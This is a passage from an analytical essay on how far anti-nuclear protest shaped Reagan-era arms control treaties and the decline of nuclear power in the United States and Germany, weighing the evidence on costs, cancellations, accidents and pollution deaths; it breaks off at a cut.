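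The speech also surprised some of Reagan's advisers, which would be odd if the group working against the freeze had planned it. About 80% of it argued for rearmament, not missile defence, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Star Wars Speech* (2004). Reagan may have been as concerned to protect the military budget as to defeat the freeze. The campaign probably affected when he announced the missile defence plan and how he worded the announcement, but there is much less reason to think that it gave him the idea.

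Whatever its origin, SDI was awkward for the movement because it was a research project, with no missile or launch site that volunteers could point to. The campaign's leaders added the subject to their fact sheets but organised no public events about it in 1983, preferring to keep working on the freeze and the missiles for Europe. Scientists took up the argument instead, and volunteers had little part in it. A team from the Union of Concerned Scientists, which included the Nobel laureate Hans Bethe, argued that the shield was unworkable, and its criticism was taken seriously in Congress and the press.

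The pollster Gallup last asked about the freeze in September 1984 and afterwards asked about the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's proposed missile shield. The Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media says Reagan's promise of a shield drew many people away from the freeze. It also says the United States had spent more than $60 billion on SDI by the end of the century without producing a working system.

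### Reagan's own wish to abolish nuclear weapons

In autumn 1983, when protest in Europe was at its height, Reagan made a remark to Shultz that is central to Wittner's argument. He said that "if things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue," perhaps he should go to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons.

The only source for the remark is Shultz's memoir, published ten years later. If he remembered it accurately, it supports both Wittner and the historians who stress Reagan's convictions. Reagan linked the proposal to political pressure, but pressure does not explain why he would choose something so drastic, or so unwelcome to his staff. He had also already talked about eliminating nuclear weapons in the SDI speech that March. In public he was still blaming the other side. In his *Radio Address to the Nation on Arms Control and Reduction*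 (1983), broadcast on 22 October, he said that no issue had taken up more of his time and complained that he was being frustrated despite American good faith.

On 16 January 1984 Reagan gave a conciliatory speech and supported "a zero option for all nuclear arms". Wittner treats the speech as a result of the protests. But Reagan had been shaken by nuclear war exercises, which had led Soviet forces to raise their alert level, and he faced an election that year. His strategist Richard Wirthlin later called public fear of nuclear war "a huge vulnerability". Any of these could have led to the speech, and we can't tell which from its date alone.

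Reagan's behaviour after his re-election is better evidence of his motives. He could not run again and the freeze campaign was shrinking, so he had little reason to pursue disarmament just to quiet protesters, yet he went further. In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing nuclear weapons by 2000. Most of the administration disliked the plan, but Reagan privately asked Shultz why they should wait until the end of the century. Stephan Kieninger's *George Shultz, Nuclear Statecraft and the Vision for a World Free of Nuclear Weapons* (2021) describes how hard Shultz worked to protect the goal of abolition.

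Maar objects that admiring accounts of Reagan as a nuclear abolitionist leave out domestic politics, and the objection is a strong one for his first term. In 1981 Reagan disliked nuclear weapons but planned to add thousands more warheads, and he had opposed every arms control agreement that earlier presidents negotiated. Knopf suggests that the freeze campaign may have helped to bring out anti-nuclear feelings that Reagan already had. That would be a joint effect of the kind Giugni describes, though nobody can measure how much the campaign and Reagan's own feelings each contributed.

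### Gorbachev's decision

In January 1985, Soviet negotiators agreed to return to the talks, two months before Gorbachev took power and while American missiles were still arriving in Europe. This is good evidence for the "strength" explanation, because the missiles had not driven Moscow away for long. In his review of Freeman's book, Luke Griffith (2025) argues that the missiles were bargaining chips that the United States could trade for the SS-20s. He thinks Freeman exaggerates the activists' influence, since Reagan ignored the freeze campaign's demand to stop producing and deploying weapons. Griffith goes too far when he says the administration never wavered from the zero option, because it offered a compromise in March 1983. Still, if a campaign had kept the missiles out of Europe, Washington would have had less to trade.

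Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik in October 1986 and agreed in principle to remove medium-range missiles from Europe and halve their strategic arsenals. They failed to complete a deal because Gorbachev insisted on limits to SDI and Reagan refused them. The following February Gorbachev dropped that condition for a deal on medium-range missiles, and the two leaders signed the INF Treaty within the year.

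According to notes taken at the time by his adviser Anatoly Chernyaev, Gorbachev told the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's inner circle, that the decision was "our response to the state of public opinion around the world". This is the best piece of evidence for the last part of Wittner's argument. It shows that Gorbachev cared about opinion abroad, though he may have wanted to win a propaganda contest as much as to satisfy the peace movement. He had also come to believe that SDI was many years from deployment, which meant he gave up less by making the concession.

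Western activists did have access to Gorbachev. The physicist Frank von Hippel and Jeremy Stone, of the Federation of American Scientists, urged Soviet officials to separate missile cuts from SDI. Forsberg also lobbied Moscow. The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov argued for the same separation at a Moscow peace forum in February 1987, with Gorbachev in the audience. After research in Soviet archives, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded that foreign scientists and peace activists had helped to prepare the ideas behind the end of the military standoff. Gorbachev said in 1988 that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations, but he was speaking to an American newspaper and had reason to flatter those groups. Most of this influence, however, came from small groups of specialists, whose work was very different from collecting signatures for a town ballot.

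The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), a conservative defence institute, argues that disarmament campaigns put far more pressure on democracies than on dictatorships. That was true of the freeze campaign, whose supporters could vote against Reagan but not Gorbachev. Gorbachev chose to listen to Western activists, but an earlier or more hardline Soviet leader might have ignored them.

Other parts of the Soviet record don't fit the "strength" explanation well. *The Nation* reports that scholars who searched the archives found no panicked reaction to Reagan's build-up and little change in Soviet military planning in the early 1980s. In July 1985 Gorbachev announced a halt to Soviet nuclear tests without waiting for the United States, which would be surprising if the Soviets feared falling behind.

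The history of the zero option is the most useful evidence for choosing between the explanations. Moscow rejected it in 1981 and was still denouncing it in 1983, but accepted its main terms in 1987, when there was less protest in the West, so protest cannot explain the timing of the breakthrough. By then the American missiles were in place and the Soviet Union had a new leader. The evidence suggests the new leader mattered more, because he also made concessions that the missiles did not require.

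Protest affected the American side indirectly. The administration had promoted the zero option for years to calm the European public, so it could hardly refuse when Gorbachev accepted. Shultz wrote that backing out would have been "political dynamite". Britain's prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, admitted that she had supported the proposal hoping Moscow would never accept it. Reagan had another motive for a deal in 1987. His government had been caught secretly selling arms to Iran, and he needed a success.

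### The campaign's aims and the weapons built

Wittner supports his claim of success by saying that, by the early 1990s, the two countries had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons and had reduced their arsenals. But Forsberg had asked for an immediate halt in 1980, and over the rest of the decade the Reagan administration deployed the MX, put hundreds of new missiles in Europe and continued work on the B-1 and stealth bombers and the Trident II submarine missile. It spent $39.5 billion, in 1996 dollars, on researching, developing, testing and producing nuclear weapons, 39% more than the government had spent in the previous eight years. Reagan also declined to join Gorbachev's testing halt.

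START cut the number of deployed warheads but did not ban new types. Macmillan's *Calling to Halt* concludes that the campaign failed to stop testing, production or deployment. The INF Treaty went further than a freeze in one respect, by eliminating the SS-20s that a freeze would have left in place. But that was closer to what the European protesters had demanded than to what the freeze campaign had.

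The halt to nuclear testing is the outcome most closely connected to the American campaign. At its 1985 conference, activists adopted the idea of a "quick freeze", in which Congress would stop work on nuclear weapons by cutting off funding. *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now* (Cortright, 2022) reports that both chambers voted to cut off money for tests after several years of lobbying, though David Cortright helped to lead SANE in the 1980s and so has an interest in crediting the campaign. Mark Hatfield, who had proposed a freeze in 1979, was a leading sponsor of the 1992 law. The Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 had also removed the main argument for developing new warheads. Even so, lobbying for a binding vote on money gave campaigners a more direct way to change policy than the advisory ballots and resolutions of 1982 and 1983.

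### What the campaign can be credited with

*Freeze!* (Maar, 2022) portrays the campaign as a transformative movement, and the White House papers justify taking the campaign seriously. It very probably softened Reagan's public language and brought forward the START talks. It also helped to make Congress less willing to pay for the MX missile, and the network it left behind contributed to the halt to nuclear testing. The case that it played a large role in the INF Treaty is much weaker. European protesters did more than the freeze campaign to produce the zero option, and Gorbachev did more to turn it into a treaty.

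Without the freeze campaign, Reagan would probably still have met Gorbachev and wanted an agreement. But he might have faced a more obedient Congress and felt less need to negotiate in his first term. The campaign therefore probably had a modest effect on the treaties.

The treaties have not lasted. START expired in 2009. The United States left the INF Treaty in August 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a missile that the treaty prohibited. New START, which had limited the two countries' long-range weapons since 2011, expired on 5 February 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation. In October 2025 President Donald Trump said he had ordered nuclear weapons testing to resume. The American and Russian arsenals are still far smaller than they were in the 1980s.

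## Nuclear power in the United States: protest, accidents and rising costs

The freeze campaign needed two governments to accept its demand, whereas opponents of nuclear power could win something by stopping a single plant. American law gave them many chances to try. An electricity company needed its state's approval, a federal permit to build a reactor and later a federal licence to run it. Opponents could contest both the permit and the licence at public hearings.

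US utilities stopped ordering reactors, although the country never adopted a phase-out like Germany's. They ordered 42 in 1973, four in 1975, two in 1978 and none from 1979 to 2003, according to the federal Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*. They also cancelled 124 of the 259 reactors ever ordered. Yet the number in operation rose from 70 at the end of 1978 to 112 in 1990, as utilities finished plants they had already begun.

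### Local opposition and site occupations

In 1958 Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E), northern California's largest utility, announced a nuclear plant at Bodega Bay, a fishing village north of San Francisco. Local people first objected that it would spoil the coast, and later that it would be unsafe so close to the San Andreas Fault. By 1963 their association had grown from about a dozen people to nearly 2,000, with a budget of $10,000. PG&E gave up the following year, after federal safety staff also came to doubt the site. *Firm Behavior and the Evolution of Activism* (Piazza and Perretti, 2019) treats this coalition as the forerunner of those that formed against many other plants a decade later.

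The victory also led PG&E to build elsewhere. The company agreed to drop plans for another scenic site, Nipomo Dunes, and in return the Sierra Club, a large conservation group, agreed to support a plant at Diablo Canyon, further along the coast. The deal split the opposition, and two reactors at Diablo Canyon were supplying electricity by 1986.

In September 1981 police arrested about 1,900 protesters during a two-week blockade of the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, but work continued. Soon afterwards a PG&E engineer discovered that the company had used the wrong drawings when designing earthquake supports. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, suspended the plant's licence. The engineering mistake held up the plant for much longer than the blockade did.

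At Seabrook, the site of the 1977 occupation, the utility finished its reactor in 1986 but could not run it commercially until 1990. By then federal rules required an evacuation plan, and the governor of neighbouring Massachusetts refused to submit one for the towns on his side of the border. The plant's main owner went bankrupt in 1988. Although the occupation did not stop construction, it helped make Seabrook a cause that a governor could take up, which fits the joint-effect model.

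### Lawsuits, hearings and state laws

Opponents also went to court. In 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ruled that regulators had to weigh the environmental effects of each reactor for themselves. Licensing slowed while regulators rewrote their procedures, then recovered. The government issued only four construction permits in 1971, 14 in 1973 and 23 in 1974.

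Hearings caused shorter delays than their critics supposed. *Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction* (Ehrlich 1979), written for the Congressional Budget Office just before the Three Mile Island accident, compared utilities' target dates with the actual ones. Weak demand for electricity and trouble raising money caused the longest delays, which averaged more than a year. Safety and environmental questions at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission typically added six months, and public intervention added about another six.

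Ehrlich estimated that an 18-month delay would raise the cost of a reactor's electricity by about 7%. At that rate, the six months due to public intervention would add little more than 2%. But this estimate leaves out any influence opponents had on the rules. Ehrlich credited many interventions with publicising important safety and environmental issues, and a problem raised at one plant could lead to new requirements at others.

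Opponents of nuclear power also sought restrictions through state law. In June 1976 Californians voted by two to one against Proposition 15, which would have restricted existing plants as well as new ones. Shortly before the vote, the legislature had passed a milder law. The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) explains that this law barred new plants until the problems of reprocessing fuel and disposing of waste had been solved. The industry argued that the law was pre-empted because only the federal government could regulate reactor safety. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983 because it accepted that the state's purpose was economic.

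By the end of 1982, state authorities had also refused to certify six reactors. Their reasons included low demand, high cost and political opposition. The California law probably prevented few reactors at first, since utilities had almost stopped ordering them by 1976. It mattered more as an obstacle to any later revival.

### How delay raises the cost of a reactor

A utility borrows heavily to build a reactor and cannot sell electricity from it until it opens. Meanwhile, interest on the loans compounds.

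Suppose a utility borrows $200 million at the start of each year for five years, $1 billion in all, at 10% interest. The first loan gathers interest for five years and the last for only one. If the plant opens on time at the end of the fifth year, the utility owes $1,343 million.

Now suppose that a dispute over the operating licence keeps the finished plant closed for two more years. Interest alone, at 10% a year, raises the debt to $1,625 million. Late delays therefore cost more than early ones, since the same dispute would have added no interest if it had taken place before the utility borrowed anything.

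Suppose also that regulators change a rule when the plant is finished, and the utility has to borrow another $150 million at once to tear out pipes and replace them. With two years' interest, that work adds about $182 million. Higher interest rates make everything worse:

| Invented plant | Debt at opening, 10% interest | Debt at opening, 15% interest |
|---|---|---|
| Opens on time | $1,343 million | $1,551 million |
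| Opens two years late | $1,625 million | $2,051 million |
| Opens two years late, with rework | $1,807 million | $2,249 million |

The example leaves out inflation, idle workers and the fuel a utility must burn elsewhere while it waits. It also treats the delay and the rule change as separate events, but each can cause the other. A new rule can require rework, which takes time, and the longer a plant takes to build, the more likely it is that the rules will change again before it opens.

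Real interest charges became severe soon after Ehrlich's study. The Environmental Law Reporter (1981), a legal journal, put interest rates at 15 to 20% a year and the cost of delay at up to $500,000 a day. It noted that attempts to shorten the process by restricting opponents' rights had failed, partly because they did not address construction problems, supply shortages and bureaucracy.

### Where the extra cost came from

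Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much, according to Jeffrey Heninger in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023). Heninger blames increasingly strict safety rules, especially those that changed during construction, but is unsure whether activists intended to make reactors too expensive or whether regulators had no incentive to keep costs down.

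The reactors themselves must have become much more expensive to build, because interest alone cannot explain a ninefold increase. In the invented example, a two-year delay at 10% interest added only 21% to the cost.

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) breaks down the rise in the cost of one standard American reactor type between 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the increase. According to an industry cost database from 1988, the causes were the spread of safety rules, redesign and rework, inspections that preoccupied managers, and low worker morale.

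The researchers then studied the cost of the containment building, the airtight shell around a reactor, from 1976 to 2017. They attributed about 30% of the increase to safety staff interrupting work on site, and the rest to design changes and to falling productivity that safety rules had not directly caused. In interviews, building workers said they were unproductive for three-quarters of their scheduled hours, mainly because poor management left them without tools and materials or with other crews in the way. But the containment building is a small part of a plant's cost, and safety concerns also influenced some of the design changes.

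In *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026) compared a well-run American reactor project of 1987 with a typical one. The first took 72 months and cost $1.46 billion before interest, while the second took 98 months and cost $2.53 billion. In their model, designers and managers caused 41% of the extra cost, builders 26%, the regulator 22% and equipment suppliers 11%. These shares depend heavily on the model's assumptions, which include an interest rate of only 4%. The comparison also leaves out any costs that regulation added to both projects.

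None of these researchers measured the effect of protest. If campaigners raised construction costs, they probably did so mainly through regulation, which appears to have been an important cause of the increase but not the largest. Regulators also had their own reasons to tighten the rules, because unforeseen problems kept appearing in working reactors.

Later projects suggest that costs can rise sharply without a mass movement. In 2013, long after the large protests had ended, utilities began building two reactors at the VC Summer plant in South Carolina and two at Vogtle in Georgia. They abandoned the VC Summer reactors in 2017 after spending $9 billion. The Vogtle reactors, finished in 2024, cost more than $30 billion, while their owners had expected to spend $14 billion. At both sites, workers placed concrete at least eight times more slowly than industry planners had assumed. Protesters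 did not cause these delays, though rules inherited from the 1970s may still have contributed.

### Falling demand and the end of new orders

Utilities had ordered reactors because they expected US electricity demand to keep growing fast. Demand grew by an average of 7.3% a year from 1960 to 1973 but only 2.2% a year over the next nine years, according to *Who Killed Nuclear Energy and How to Revive It* (Penney, 2022). At 7.3%, demand doubles in about ten years, while at 2.2% it takes more than 30. Utilities that had planned for the faster rate had far more plants on order than they needed.

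Utilities quickly began postponing reactors after the oil crisis of 1973. By the end of September 1974, they had postponed 70 because demand had weakened and money was hard to raise during high inflation, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. Nuclear plants were the obvious ones to postpone because they cost more and took longer to build than coal or gas plants.

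Orders had almost ended before the Three Mile Island accident. Utilities ordered only 13 reactors from 1975 to 1978, compared with 70 in 1973 and 1974 combined. By the end of 1978, they had also made 53 of the 124 cancellations. Penney counts 80 cancellations between 1974 and 1978, but the official table shows 46 for those years. By either count, the accident cannot have started the decline.

The timing also weakens the case that mass protest caused the fall in orders. Newspaper reports of anti-nuclear demonstrations became common only after 1975, and the Seabrook occupation was in 1977. Local opposition, lawsuits and hearings began earlier and may have discouraged some orders, but the sudden fall in 1975 fits the slump in demand much better.

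Utilities' own explanations support this. A 1983 Energy Information Administration study examined the 100 reactors cancelled by the end of 1982, on which utilities had spent about $10 billion. Lower demand forecasts were a reason for about half the cancellations. Lack of money contributed to 44 and regulation to 37, while 18 reactors had lost their cost advantage over other plants. These figures overlap because many cancellations had several causes. Companies may have preferred to blame regulators or the economy for their own mistakes, but the agency checked each explanation against industry data and found lower demand forecasts and lack of money convincing. It did not consider regulation a sufficient reason on its own, though regulation could make a reactor too slow or expensive to be worth finishing. *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), a report by Congress's auditor,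 the GAO, reached a similar view, listing doubts about the acceptability of nuclear power alongside demand, finance, regulation and construction problems.

### Three Mile Island

In January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island on 28 March, the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, called on the government to close that plant and 15 other reactors. The group believed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was understating the risk of an accident. The NRC also withdrew its support for its main study of accident risk that month.

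After the accident, the NRC issued no operating licences for ten months. It also began requiring evacuation plans and inspected plants more strictly. Productivity at reactor construction sites fell sharply between 1979 and 1980. From 1979 on, utilities cancelled another 71 reactors and ordered no new ones. The industry's decline began before the accident, but the accident made recovery much harder and raised the cost of plants on which utilities had already spent large sums.

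Evacuation planning also gave local governments a way to block a finished plant. At Shoreham, on Long Island in New York, Suffolk County decided in 1983 that it could not evacuate residents safely and refused to take part in an emergency plan, and the state's governor supported it. Shoreham received a full-power licence in April 1989, but its owner shut it two months later and never restarted it. Opponents very probably changed the outcome here, because the reactor was complete and licensed, but they needed both the accident and sympathetic officials to do it.

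Nationally, orders for new plants would probably have collapsed in the mid-1970s even without protest. Campaigners had more influence on individual plants and on the industry's chances of recovery. When GAO reviewed the industry again in 1989, it named strong public opposition and increased costs as obstacles to new plants. The industry puts more weight on economics. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA* attributes the lack of new construction between 1977 and 2013 largely to cheaper gas-fired power and the delays of earlier decades.

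### How protest responded to cancelled and completed reactors

Utilities' decisions also affected the movement. Piazza and Perretti studied 237 planned reactors and 341 anti-nuclear protests reported in the *New York Times* between 1960 and 1995. They compared protest over time in 2,025 counties within 100 miles of a proposed reactor, controlling for income, population, politics, earlier protest and national trends.

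Anti-nuclear protest in nearby counties rose by about 27% after each reactor cancellation and fell by about 14% after each completion. Protests on other subjects rose by about 2% after a completion. The results were similar for counties within 50 or 150 miles of a reactor.

Piazza and Perretti think that victories encouraged activists and attracted supporters, while defeats led people to stop protesting or move on to other causes. In Montague, Massachusetts, a farmer named Sam Lovejoy sabotaged a weather tower at the site of a planned nuclear plant in 1974 and turned himself in. The utility postponed the plant the next year. Lovejoy and other local activists then helped found the Clamshell Alliance, which organised the Seabrook occupation.

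But the 27% figure probably overstates the effect of a cancellation, because a planned reactor also tended to increase protest nearby, by about 18%, and cancelling it removed that source of alarm. The study also doesn't test whether protest caused cancellations. Activists could celebrate a victory even if the utility had cancelled the reactor because it no longer needed the electricity.

The geography of protest is another reason for caution, because campaigners were often strongest where fewer reactors were planned. Demonstrations were common in the Northeast, near big cities and on the West Coast, but there were relatively few in the South and Midwest, where utilities planned many of their reactors.

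### Safety, coal and health

The clearest evidence on side effects comes from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government-owned utility in the South. NRC inspectors found 652 violations at its Browns Ferry plant in Alabama between 1981 and 1984. An independent review of its Sequoyah plant in Tennessee concluded that operators could not be sure of shutting the reactors down safely in an accident. TVA closed both plants in 1985. Sequoyah stayed closed for about three years, and most of Browns Ferry for longer.

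Stricter inspections found serious faults. Campaigners can claim some credit if their warnings helped bring about the inspections, although the accident at Three Mile Island was the more immediate cause. Nobody can say whether the closures prevented another accident. American reactors later became much more reliable, producing 90% of their possible output in 2002, up from 57% in 1982, but reliability is only indirect evidence of safety.

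The closures also did measurable harm to infant health. Severnini (2014), in *Nuclear Shutdown, Coal Power Generation, and Infant Health*, found that TVA's coal plants replaced the lost nuclear electricity almost unit for unit. Severnini compared births in the 18 months before and after the closures, using counties where coal plants' output had hardly changed as a control group. Where particle pollution rose above 50 micrograms per cubic metre, average birth weight fell by about 134 grams, or roughly 5%. The study found no clear effect at lower levels. *Nature Energy* published it in 2017, and Science News covered it in *When coal replaces a cleaner energy source, health is on the line*.

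The babies were smaller because coal replaced reactors that had already been running. It is less clear what replaced the reactors that utilities never built. Electricity demand had slowed, so the country did not need all of them, and utilities also cancelled 39 coal, oil and gas units between 1972 and 1982. But the Energy Information Administration thought in 1983 that many of the cancelled reactors would have been worth finishing, mainly because they could have replaced electricity from oil and gas.

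Heninger gives a much larger estimate of what the country lost. If nuclear power replaced coal for a fifth of American electricity, it would prevent about 20,000 early deaths a year from air pollution, or about 2,000 if it replaced gas. These figures do not measure the harm done by protesters, because only a fraction of the missing reactors can be attributed to them, and some of those would not have replaced coal. Even a small fraction could mean many deaths over several decades, which the campaigners did not intend.

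### The reversal of 2025–26

In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed four executive orders to speed up nuclear construction. They set a goal of raising capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050 and required the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. In the late 1970s the review for a construction permit alone took about 30 months.

The orders also required the NRC to reconsider a rule that plants must keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable". Penney had argued in 2022 that this standard made new reactors almost impossible to build, because a regulator could always ask for a little less radiation at a little more expense. Supporters think the rule is a sensible precaution, given the uncertainty about the health effects of small doses.

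If the cost studies are right, faster licensing will solve only part of the problem. A utility that begins building before the design is complete, or leaves its workers waiting for materials, can still lose billions of dollars. Faster approval would also leave opponents less time to find mistakes like the one at Diablo Canyon.

Demand has changed too. Technology companies need large amounts of electricity for AI data centres, and some have offered to sign long-term contracts for it, which makes a reactor easier to finance. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island. The reactor's owner had closed it in 2019 because it was losing money, and now plans to restart it. In January 2026 Meta announced agreements with three nuclear companies, covering existing plants and new designs.

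The earlier campaign's gains have been easier to reverse where they depended on weak demand than where opponents had put them into law. In 2022 California's legislature voted to keep Diablo Canyon open for up to five years beyond its planned closure in 2025, but left the 1976 restriction on new plants in place.

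## Nuclear power in Germany: from local protest to a national phase-out

Germany passed a law that closed working reactors, whereas American utilities stopped ordering new ones without being legally required to. Germany had 19 reactors in 2000, which produced almost 30% of its electricity. The last three shut down on 15 April 2023, 48 years after farmers occupied a building site at Wyhl, a village near the French border.

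### Wyhl and the courts

On 18 February 1975 about 300 local people, most of them middle-aged farmers and winegrowers, walked onto the site of the planned reactor and stopped the machines. They worried about their vineyards and resented officials for limiting public debate. The historian Stephen Milder writes in *Das „Beispiel Wyhl“ im Oberrheintal* that two days later hundreds of police arrived to clear about 150 people from the site, including priests, students and housewives. A crowd of 20,000 to 30,000 people soon took the site back, and the occupation lasted ten months, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database. The occupiers ran a "popular university" with more than 60 courses and invited supporters of nuclear power to lecture as well.

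The Wyhl occupation followed four years of organising. Writing for the Environment & Society Portal in 2013, Milder lists earlier protests on both sides of the Rhine, including a week-long trial occupation in Switzerland and the occupation of a lead works in Alsace. Scientists from nearby Freiburg gave the farmers technical arguments. Activists who tried to repeat the occupation at Brokdorf and Grohnde, in northern Germany, lacked this preparation and met police who had learned from Wyhl. Both attempts ended in pitched battles.

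Clean Energy Wire's *The history behind Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2021) credits the occupation with stopping construction at Wyhl, but the courts also helped. A Freiburg court halted the work in March 1975. A higher court lifted the halt that autumn, and in 1977 the Freiburg judges withdrew the permit because the design had no protection against a burst reactor vessel. By the time the higher court overruled them in 1982, the state government was coming to see the plant as less urgent, and it was never built. The occupiers had made the site too contentious to build on quickly, and the lawsuits then delayed construction through the years when the utility most wanted the electricity.

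### A party to carry the demand

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, about 200,000 people demonstrated in Hanover and Bonn. The next year, activists from the anti-nuclear and other movements founded the Greens. *Between Grassroots Protest and Green Politics* traces the party back to places like Wyhl, where anger at officials had turned a dispute about farming into one about democracy.

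The voting system helped the anti-nuclear movement a great deal. German parties that win at least 5% of the vote get seats roughly in proportion to their support, so a small party can enter parliament and may later decide who governs. The Greens passed that threshold in 1983.

The Social Democrats (SPD), one of the two main parties, led the governments that expanded nuclear power in the 1970s. They lost office in 1982. In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and fallout reached much of West Germany. That August an SPD conference voted to give up nuclear power within ten years. The movement had given the SPD a rival for its younger voters, but the party changed its position only after the disaster, when it was in opposition and no longer responsible for the country's reactors. In *Atomkraft, Nein Danke*, Graham (2014) draws on the sociologist Dieter Rucht to argue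 that established parties generally respond to an issue once a competitor can win votes with it.

No new commercial reactor opened after 1989. Protests in the 1990s were mostly about shipments of nuclear waste and possible storage sites. The Greens campaigned for reactor closures at each election, whether or not people were protesting. In 1998 they won only 6.7% of the vote, but the SPD needed their seats to form a government.

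### The first phase-out and its partial reversal

The utilities' licences had no end date and carried strong legal guarantees. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Germany*, the Greens threatened to curtail those licences without compensation if talks failed. In June 2000 the companies accepted a compromise. Each reactor could produce a fixed amount of further electricity, based on a working life of 32 years, and then had to close. The last one was expected to close in about 2022. The agreement became law in 2002, along with a ban on new plants.

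Campaigners had won a slow phase-out. Only two reactors closed under the coalition, in 2003 and 2005. The other main party, the Christian Democrats (CDU), also did not support the law, and its leader, Angela Merkel, called it a "destruction of national property". She became chancellor in 2005 but had to govern with the SPD until 2009. In 2010, with a new coalition partner that shared her view, she extended the lives of the seven oldest reactors by eight years and of the other ten by 14. About 40,000 people protested in Berlin that autumn but did not change the decision.

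### Why Fukushima changed German law

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck Japan and led to three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Within days, more than 40,000 people formed a 45-kilometre human chain from Stuttgart to a nearby reactor, according to DW's *Germany's nuclear phaseout explained*. Organisers had planned the chain before the accident to protest against the 2010 extension. On 14 and 15 March Merkel suspended the extension and took the oldest reactors offline for three months. About 250,000 people demonstrated across the country in the weeks after the accident.

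On 27 March the CDU lost an election in Baden-Württemberg, the state that includes Wyhl, after governing there for 58 years. The election led to Germany's first Green state premier. In June more than 80% of the members of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, voted to close eight reactors immediately and the other nine by 2022. The Left party voted against because it wanted a faster exit.

Fukushima was a warning shot about nuclear power in general, but it revealed little about German reactors, which do not face tsunamis. France and the United States did little more than review safety, and Britain approved a new plant that July. Merkel herself may explain some of the difference. As late as 2006 she had called it "absurd" to close safe plants, and the German broadcaster DW reports that the accident changed her mind. Fear of losing the state election explains the speed of her first announcement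 better than it explains the permanent closures, which her government proposed after the loss.

But she also faced conditions that leaders elsewhere did not. Germany already had a phase-out law with a timetable, which her government had weakened only six months earlier, so reversing that decision meant returning to a familiar plan. The Greens could take votes and offices from her party. The opposition also made it easy for her to change course. *Revisiting the Exit from Nuclear Energy in Germany with NLP* (2024) summarises research by Haunss, Dietz and Nullmeier on the newspaper debate that spring. They found that opposition parties took up doubts that some members of the government were already voicing and pushed them further, rather than fighting the government head-on.

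The companies that owned the reactors also had less to lose from closing them than one might expect. They faced a tax on nuclear fuel and heavy spending to keep old reactors running, and they owned coal plants that would earn more once the reactors closed.

This is a good example of the joint-effect model. The 2010 extension would probably have lasted at least until the next change of government if the Fukushima accident had not happened. Merkel would also have had no phase-out law to return to, and much less reason to fear losing votes, without the movement.

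The Greens were back in government when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and gas supplies fell. Their liberal coalition partner wanted to run the last three reactors into 2024. Chancellor Olaf Scholz settled the dispute by ordering the reactors to stay open until mid-April 2023, about three and a half months past their deadline, as DW's *Germany and nuclear power* describes. The Greens, who had kept demanding a phase-out through years of little protest, still supported the shutdown, though about two-thirds of Germans opposed it shortly before the reactors closed.

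### What replaced the reactors

*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates that the phase-out cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly through deaths caused by air pollution. This figure depends on an estimate of how Germany's other power plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open.

Jarvis's doctoral thesis, *Studies in Empirical Policy Evaluation* (2020), contains a late draft of the study and explains the method. Electricity markets generally use the plants that are cheapest to run first. Reactors cost little to run, so if Germany had kept them, it would have needed less power from coal and gas plants, and the more expensive of those would have run less often. The researchers trained a machine learning model on hourly records from 2010 to 2019, including demand, weather, fuel prices and the features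 of each plant. They then used the model to predict every plant's output with and without the closures, and took the difference as the effect.

On data it had not seen, the model explained 96% of the variation in plants' average output over a year. For single hours it explained only 53% or 63% (the thesis gives both numbers). It is therefore much better suited to national totals than to the behaviour of one plant on one day.

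On average, the closures cut nuclear output by 56 terawatt-hours (56 billion kilowatt-hours) a year, or about 40%. Hard coal plants produced 17 terawatt-hours more, plants burning lignite, a dirtier brown coal, produced 6 more, and gas and oil plants together produced 8 more. Germany also exported less and imported more, which made up another 14. Wind and solar power supplied 15, but the researchers based this figure on an assumption that the phase-out had encouraged enough new wind and solar plants to produce an extra 30 terawatt-hours a year by 2020.

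They then worked out how much more sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and fine particles the coal plants had released, and used existing estimates of the harm these do to arrive at about 700 extra deaths a year. As a check, they measured how readings at pollution monitors rose and fell with the output of nearby plants, which gave about 370. Jarvis prefers the higher number because it covers more pollutants and takes better account of how they spread.

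The central estimate of the phase-out's net cost is €3 billion a year, of which those 700 deaths account for €1.8 billion. More expensive electricity production adds €1.2 billion and illness €0.1 billion, while lower accident and waste costs subtract €0.2 billion. Carbon dioxide emissions in Germany rose by about 23 million tonnes a year. The thesis leaves this increase out of the total because the European Union caps emissions from power plants, so extra emissions in Germany should force cuts elsewhere.

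### How many deaths?

People often cite a figure of 1,100 deaths a year. It comes from a working paper that the same researchers released in January 2020, and World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out* helped to publicise it. The estimates changed as the work went on:

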